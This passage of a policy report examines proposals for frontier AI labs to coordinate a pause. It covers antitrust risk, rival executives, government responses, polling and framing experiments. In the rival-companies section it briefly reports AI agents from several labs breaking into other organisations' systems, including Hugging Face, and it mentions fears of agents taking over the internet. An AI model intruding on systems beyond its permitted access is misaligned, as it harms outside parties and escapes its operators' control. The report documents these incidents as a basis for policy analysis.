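American companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published by Lawfare. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements among competitors to limit output. A court could see a coordinated pause that way, since the companies would be promising one another to hold back new products.

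The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

- If each company decides alone to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
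- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, they run the greatest risk.

Commitments, notice to competitors, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The conditions that Anthropic set in June to make a pause credible are therefore the ones most likely to raise legal concerns for the company.

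A safety defence might fail. When an association of engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. Even so, a company could face years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from states, which don't have to follow the federal government's lead.

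Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, could issue guidance on safety agreements. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could also require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

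This gives Amodei a respectable reason for asking Congress to act in November. He would need a law, or at least official guidance, to coordinate safely with his rivals, though a cynic could say he wants the law to burden them. Felstead does not want to give AI companies a general exemption. The existing law that hinders an honest pause also protects customers from companies that use safety as cover for collusion.

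### Rival companies

| Executive | Response in September | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In favour if others join | A leading developer that had put off its stock offering for the year |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed with Amodei | A newer developer whose parent company, SpaceX, was about to go public in June |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Endorsed the general direction | Part of Google, which has many other businesses |
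| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Rejected a coordinated slowdown | Trying to catch up with the leaders |

Altman gave the fullest explanation, writing on X that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. He added that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies justified recklessness. Huamani reported that OpenAI had also joined Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. The pause and the commitment are better evidence of OpenAI's position than Altman's post, although the company had also released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, a few days before the Axios report.

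Musk has given less reason to believe him. Three days after Amodei's essay, Fortune reported that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. This suggests that agreeing with Amodei had not yet required him to give up much, though it does not contradict his endorsement, because pacing allows training to continue.

Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down before Amodei's September essay. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, had already named him among the leaders who did.

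Zuckerberg argued that coordination was unnecessary. He wrote that people would not want agents "that are misaligned with them", so companies had "a strong natural incentive" to make agents do what users ask (quoted in Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He also pointed to legal liability as a reason. According to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* (2026), he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse AI as an example of caution without coordination.

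ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted each company to take responsibility for its own technology. In Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he accepted that companies could pause over safety concerns. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, nevertheless placed him closer to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

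The market argument works best when the person harmed is the customer. Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, so it could not protect itself by choosing a better product. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that by October, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. For victims who are not customers, Zuckerberg's case depends mostly on liability. Yet Meta had opposed California's SB 1047, which included liability for certain catastrophes. That opposition fits poorly with his argument, though Meta may have objected to other parts of the bill.

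Zuckerberg has a commercial motive too. The local news site SFist focused on it in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026), which described him as trying to keep Meta from "being stymied in catching up". A limit on progress could preserve the current ranking, which would suit the leading companies better than Meta.

### Officials in Washington

The Trump administration was already treating frontier AI as a security matter before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. On June 2, two days before the post, the White House issued an executive order directing agencies to develop classified tests for identifying the most capable models. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project worried that Anthropic's account of the risks would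 strengthen the government's tendency to see AI as a weapon in its competition with China.

On June 12 the Commerce Department, citing national security powers, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University suggested, apparently as a joke, that officials had read Anthropic's proposal closely and decided to act before it was too late. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers, but argued that their safeguards were strong and that the capability in question was widely available from other companies' models. Although Anthropic had just asked for a way to restrain AI, it could reasonably dispute the order, which applied only to Anthropic, because its June proposal applied to all AI companies.

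David Sacks argued that Anthropic's warning was a pretext for winning government protection and suppressing cheaper open-source models. He said the company was comparing AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it.

President Trump objected more to slowing AI development than to the claim that AI is dangerous. In September he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the government could add guardrails, but complained that "negative forces" were raising concerns they should not be raising. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, likewise report that he opposed a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage.

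Despite the race argument, he cooperated with China on accidents. During a state visit that same month, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his November essay. This suggests the administration thought AI accidents could happen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came closer to Amodei's proposals because, by his account, it supported something like embedded evaluators. This overlap does not show that the White House accepted his reasons or wanted the later steps of his plan.

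Democrats Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

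The bill goes far beyond anything the companies requested, and a ban on present systems would destroy much of their business. Alexander had argued that companies would be foolish to frighten people in the hope of getting mild rules, and the bill supports that argument. It also shows that a legislator can share the companies' fear of superintelligence without adopting the rules they prefer.

CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported in October that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency can act against deceptive practices, so investigators may have reason to compare what a company tells the public about safety with its internal records. If they do, the company's warnings could become evidence in a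 case against it.

Officials responded to the warnings in different ways. Sacks called them a pretext, Trump complained about the people behind them, and the accord supported one of Amodei's remedies. The Commerce Department and the FTC concentrated on particular models and incidents, so they did not need to trust a company's predictions. The British parliamentary committee that questioned Anthropic about its redactions treated the company's claims as possible evidence and asked to see what they were based on.

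### A reading from Fudan

Fudan University's analysis appeared on June 17, before many of these events. Its five authors saw the proposed pause as part of a longer effort to build a safety story that would strengthen Anthropic's position. They argued that the same figures could alarm governments and impress investors, because evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was also evidence that Anthropic was ahead.

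They emphasised the company's military and intelligence work. They said Claude had been the first frontier model authorised for use on classified American networks, and argued that Anthropic's well-known refusals over surveillance and weapons mainly protected Americans. This criticism is fair for the ban on domestic surveillance, which does nothing for people abroad, but less convincing for the ban on fully autonomous weapons, because foreigners would be the most likely targets.

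The authors also found it suspicious that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after its post. But they noted that the proposed pause depended on other companies taking part, and none had agreed to. They doubted that any pause could work because start-ups, universities and open-source groups all develop AI. That would be a serious objection to a ban on all AI research, but most of those groups are far from the frontier.

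The Fudan analysis is not a Chinese government statement, and its writers have a national perspective, as American officials do. Still, their suspicion that a slowdown could become a tool of competition between states is understandable. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it advanced chips, so someone in Shanghai could accept his account of the danger and still see his proposal as a plan to keep China behind.

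### What agreement added

The rivals' support made it harder to call Anthropic's plan a trick against them. But the leading companies could also have a shared commercial motive, because a slowdown would make it harder for others to catch up. Zuckerberg's opposition fits that explanation, but Musk's support does not fit it well, because xAI entered the field late.

Independent experts did more to support the claim about danger, though they were not always independent of one another. In September, Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, so he had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic. But in 2017 he and Amodei were the only two members of OpenAI's safety team, and they had worked together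 on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. His agreement is evidence from a well-informed outsider, but not from someone who reached the same view separately.

The surveys are less vulnerable to this problem because they include well over a thousand researchers, many of whom have never worked with anyone at Anthropic. Their results are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they can't confirm Amodei's more specific fear that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A change of mind by Huang or Zuckerberg would be stronger evidence for a claim like that, since each would be arguing against his own company's interests.

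## What opinion polls show about trust and support for a slowdown

Well before AI companies made their calls in 2026, most Americans wanted them to go slowly. In May 2025, 77% told the Axios Harris poll that companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). The other 23% preferred moving fast, even if that led to mistakes. That December, eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll chose a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

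### Opinion before and after the calls

Several pollsters asked more directly about speed in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) came out in June, the same month as Anthropic's post, but Pew had interviewed people from February 17 to 23. In early May, YouGov's poll for the Economist (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) gave the figures by party as 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

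YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*) a similar question from May 29 to June 1. The poll ended three days before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In it, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said "too quickly", which implies roughly 65% overall.

In late September, after the heads of four frontier developers had endorsed a slower pace, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The table also includes an early 2026 poll that asked about the use of AI instead of its development, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by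 artificial intelligence*.

| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Early in the year | Registered voters | Use of AI | 60% | 30% about right, 6% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | US adults | AI's advance | 63% | 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| Economist and YouGov | May 9–11 | Americans | AI's advance | 71% | 2% too slow |
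| Economist and YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | AI's advance | About 65% | 22% about right, 1% too slow |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Development of AI in the US | 64% | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Comparing these polls is not a sound way to judge the effect of the companies' calls. Comparing early May with September might suggest that the calls backfired, while comparing February with September might suggest that they did nothing. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Without Pew's unsure respondents, the February figure would be 75%. Concern therefore either barely moved between February and September or fell by about ten points, depending on whether one counts the unsure respondents. The two YouGov results also differ by about six points, although YouGov conducted both polls within a month of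 each other and before any of the calls.

The gap between the parties appears to have grown. Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" in YouGov's second poll, and 22 points more likely in AP-NORC's (76% to 54%). President Trump spoke against a slowdown between the two polls, which may have influenced Republicans, but the change of pollster and question may also explain part of the difference.

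Asking the same people the same question twice is a better way to look for change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a national panel surveyed from February 17 to March 20 and again from June 16 to July 19. Each round had about 1,300 adults, and 1,241 people took part in both. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. Chance could easily account for either change.

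In the same panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, so Annenberg's method could detect a large change in opinion. It found none on regulation in the weeks after Anthropic's post, though the data are still consistent with a rise of up to seven points. Annenberg did not ask about a slowdown.

Only two rough checks are available for September. Reuters and Ipsos regularly ask whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, an increase about the size of the poll's margin of error. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 1,277 adults over the four days to September 20, and 69% of them had followed reports of the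 companies' calls for a slower pace and more oversight, according to Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026).

### Slow down, stop or ban

People who say AI is developing "too fast" may want quite different remedies. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and nearly a third were unsure or did not answer.

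Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, found more support for stopping, with 48% agreeing that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The difference is probably due largely to the alternatives offered. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown, while the reported alternative in Politico's poll was to continue building powerful AI for its potential benefits.

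*AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, shows how much the alternative matters. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, a week after Anthropic's post. One proposal would temporarily ban building AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

| Choice offered to the same voters | First option | Second option | Not sure |
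|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or required safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for what amounts to a pause was therefore either 63% or 21%, depending on the question. The two results are consistent because a voter can prefer safety rules to a ban and a ban to nothing. An advocate of a pause could accurately cite the first result, and a company lobbyist could accurately cite the second.

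AIPI's most lopsided results came from statements that few people would reject. For example, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, but the poll gave them no argument against this. When AIPI asked about shared international safety standards, it included opposing arguments, such as that China would continue without restrictions, and support was 55%. The policies are different, so the counterarguments may explain only part of the gap. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until safety was proven. The institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, so its question is worth reading carefully, though other pollsters also found majorities in favour of caution.

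The race argument does not seem to remove that majority. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said to stay ahead of the rest of the world. However, "safely and responsibly" is an appealing phrase, and the question did not ask people to accept that China might take the lead as a result. Politico's results suggest that some people fear AI without supporting a pause. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but 44% favoured a pause and 40% preferred to continue. Kamala Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

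In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted a slowdown, the option closest to what Amodei proposed in September. The 30% who wanted development to stop went further than any frontier developer has.

### Trust in the people making the calls

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. Three percent said a lot, 21% somewhat, 29% not so much, and 45% not at all.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, so it only indirectly measures trust in frontier developers.

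More than two-thirds of young adults in the CNBC and Generation Lab poll distrusted each of seven named executives to expand the use of AI responsibly, according to Common Dreams (2026). The seven include Amodei, Altman and Musk, who favour a slowdown, and Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who oppose one. Young people also distrust the executives who tell them not to worry, so Amodei's warnings do not seem to be the main reason they distrust him.

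| Survey | Whom people judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, published September 30, 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | Trust in general | 24% had a lot or some |
| Gallup and Bentley, 2026 | Businesses | Responsible use of AI | 27% had a lot or some |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, 2026, ages 18 to 34 | Nine named technology executives | Responsible expansion of AI | 35% trusted the highest-rated |
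| Anthropic, late 2025, nearly 52,000 Americans | AI companies | Decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trusted them |
| Walter, Ophir and colleagues, February 2025 | AI scientists | Trustworthiness | 2.97 out of 5 |

The polls suggest that people trust AI scientists somewhat more than AI companies, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ. A warning signed by researchers might therefore persuade more people than the same warning from their employers, and an experiment can test this.

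In a social media post quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that people suspected the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He doubted that public relations would help and thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might.

### What people think the companies want

CBS News (2026) came a little closer than the trust surveys to asking whether people believe the companies' warnings. It asked 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15 whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI’s use to" do each of four things. Seventy-eight percent said the companies and developers were doing so to give themselves more power, and 78% said to replace human workers. But 71% also said to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% said to make tasks easier for people.

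Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have said yes to both power and scientific progress. Many people evidently think the companies have mixed motives, as Mollick did when he saw both marketing and sincere beliefs in Anthropic's June post. However, CBS asked why companies promote AI, and someone could suspect them of wanting power when they sell their products but not when they warn about them.

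When Politico asked about the warnings themselves, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. News coverage might have suggested a higher figure, since the commercial-motive frame was prominent in June. Landymore concluded that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying" and that the sceptics were a loud minority. But the other 74% did not all say the warnings were sincere. Some may have been unsure, and others may have suspected a different motive, such as a wish to shape regulation. People who wanted a slowdown also did not necessarily get the idea from AI leaders, since so many had wanted one a year earlier.

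### Distrusting the companies and agreeing with them

The Quinnipiac poll asked the same adults about trust and about a slowdown. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 77% wanted the companies to slow down or stop, so at least 51% must have held both views ($74+77-100=51$). Eighty-six percent wanted to require independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development, so at least 60% both supported that requirement and distrusted the leaders.

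So at least about half of Americans distrust the people who run AI companies and also agree with several of them about the direction of policy. These views are consistent, since people who doubt that Amodei will expand AI responsibly have a good reason to want limits on Anthropic, whatever they think of his essays. But they may not share his reasons or accept his terms, and at least three explanations would fit the same poll results.

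People may have worried about AI for years and reached their view without the companies' influence. The polls from 2025 and early 2026 fit this explanation well, as does the lack of change in Annenberg's panel. If it is right, people who never heard about the companies' calls should support a slowdown about as much as people who did. Reuters and Ipsos could check this with the answers they already have, since up to 400 of their respondents had not followed the news, enough for a rough comparison. But people who follow AI news may differ in other ways, so the check should compare people with a similar interest in the news.

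People may want a slowdown mostly because they expect AI to take their work, while the companies stress loss of control when they call for one. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a CBS News poll of 2,500 adults from March 16 to 19, people who expected job losses were more likely to want to restrict AI (*poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, 2026).

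That comparison is inconclusive, because people who fear for their jobs may also fear losing control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator*.

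In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears criminal use of AI or losing their job could support Amodei's slowdown and still be disappointed by it. He wants the extra time to make models safe, so a slowdown might delay job losses but would not prevent them.

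People may want limits on AI because they distrust the companies. In AIPI's poll, 62% wanted the government to set and check safety standards, while 24% preferred standards that companies set and check themselves. Differences between parties also fit this explanation. Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses in Gallup's survey, at 35%, and they were less likely than Democrats to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

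The evidence on age is less consistent. Adults under 30 trust businesses' use of AI less than the public as a whole, and AP-NORC found them more worried than people over 60 about the pace of AI. But an earlier Fox News poll found people over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say AI use was moving too quickly, and in YouGov's late May poll adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to be satisfied with the pace. Young people's views may have become more negative during 2026, or the questions may have meant different things to them.

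Annenberg's panel also suggests that wanting regulation doesn't depend entirely on disliking AI. In the summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users.

Pollsters could separate the three explanations with comparisons like these:

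| Explanation | Whom to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier concern | People who had and had not heard of the companies' calls, with similar interest in news | Similar support for a slowdown in both groups |
| Jobs | People who expect job losses but do not fear loss of control, and people with the opposite worries | More support in the group worried about jobs |
| Distrust | People with equal concern about AI's dangers but different levels of trust in AI leaders | More support among the distrustful |

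Quinnipiac asked about trust, human survival and the pace of AI development in one survey, so its pollsters have most of the data needed for the last comparison. The published totals are not enough, because they don't show how many of the people who trust AI leaders also want to slow down or stop; it could be all of them or hardly any.

Americans have little confidence in the government on AI either. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) put the share of doubters at two-thirds. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one. This distrust may partly explain the appeal of "independent" standards in Quinnipiac's question. When asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, the Future of Life Institute's respondents likewise put international scientific organisations, government regulators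 and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies. Embedded evaluators fit that preference better if somebody other than the companies chooses them.

### Countries where trust is higher

Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average was 54%, and the figures for Singapore and Indonesia were 81% and 76%.

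Feelings about AI follow a similar pattern. In spring 2025, Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous about AI products, while North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. A third of Americans expected AI to improve their own job, compared with 40% of people across all countries. Stanford HAI adds that 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60% of people in India, Mexico, Nigeria and several other countries expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

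If either distrust or fear for jobs drives the demand for a slowdown, that demand should be weaker in Southeast Asia than in the United States. These surveys did not ask about a slowdown, though, and it would be hard to separate the two explanations by comparing countries, because people in more trusting countries are often more optimistic about jobs too. Trust in government could also increase support for a slowdown. A Singaporean who expects the state to regulate AI well may be more willing to let it limit the pace of development than an American who expects the government to regulate AI badly.

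People can be enthusiastic about AI and still worry about it. Across the Ipsos countries, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said they made them nervous. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by 2 points. Some of the apparent enthusiasm in poorer countries may also be due to unrepresentative samples. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found high trust in AI at work in Nigeria, but its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population.

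Amodei's plan ends with an agreement between the United States, its allies and authoritarian governments, so opinion abroad matters. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People abroad might therefore be more suspicious of a slowdown that the US government designed at the request of American companies than of one in which Europe visibly took part.

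## What experiments show about frames and messengers

Experiments can show how a particular story or speaker affects people's opinions, which polls can't. Several good experiments test how people respond to stories about AI risk. There is much less evidence on AI executives as messengers, and most of it comes from older research on criminals, politicians and food companies.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

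Critics often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

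Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines with a few lines of text under each. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's described immediate harms, and the third's described benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

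The existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
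| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. The only negative change of the seven is also the largest in the table, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A critic could fairly cite it, but it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

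These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a person can rate both dangers higher without giving anything up, while a legislator who spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

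Some critics also think that talk of existential risk adds to the hype around AI and attracts investment, which then makes present harms worse or easier to ignore. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry, but a survey of newspaper readers could not settle which explanation is right.

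### Longer articles about risks and benefits

A full article may do more than a headline. In May 2024, a team with funding from Georgia State University gave about 1,700 Americans one of two mock news articles, each just over 400 words long. One described how AI could benefit health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described what could go wrong in the same areas. A control group of 1,330 people read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

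| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

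The risks article had more effect than the benefits article on every outcome. It reduced support for developing AI much more than it increased support for regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted regulation.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which weakens the comparison between them. Comparing the readers of the two articles with each other avoids most of this problem, and those readers differed by 1.2 points on the first outcome.

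The risks in the article were also mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. When Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave people a single sentence suggesting that AI could "spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who had not seen the sentence. One sentence is a weak treatment, so the small difference doesn't show that arguments about extinction are unpersuasive.

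In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used texts closer to the companies' warnings. They recruited participants online between January and May 2026, and 97 of them read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their views about people losing control of AI.

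The drop in confidence would matter for Amodei, who wants governments to rely on mandatory tests, because a frightening warning could make people doubt the remedy that comes with it. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the later questions may themselves have led to more pessimistic answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable.

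The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, for example by saying that models "think". The human terms made little or no difference to most of their opinions. Changing the wording therefore had much less effect than changing the subject, which fits Cacciatore and colleagues' objection to research on emphasis frames.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger shift in a less typical group, 89 people surveyed at a Harvard book talk on existential risk. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to shift more. There was no control group, and an audience whose median estimate started at 50% is hardly representative of the public. The event also included a two-sided conversation, which most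 readers of a news report don't get.

### Which risks people would act on

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

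The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. This method stops people from calling everything important, which the rating scales in the Zurich experiments allowed. A message scores zero if people choose it as most and least compelling equally often.

Jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children also did very well, with little difference between the three versions. Existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

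Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their co-authors came from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Seismic has an interest in finding messages that work, and it recommends the ones that performed best. But its members say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to rank last.

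The test's limits matter more than who sponsored it. A forced ranking always puts something last, so the result doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to move anyone. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so the most compelling message may not persuade the most people to sign a petition.

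Together with the Zurich results, the ranking suggests that Anthropic's June post could have made loss of control seem more plausible to people without making it their main reason to want a slowdown. The ranking also gives some reason to doubt that companies talk about extinction to win over the public, since a company that only wanted to stir people up would have done better to talk about their jobs and children. It doesn't rule out that companies talk about extinction to impress investors.

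### What the speaker's reputation does

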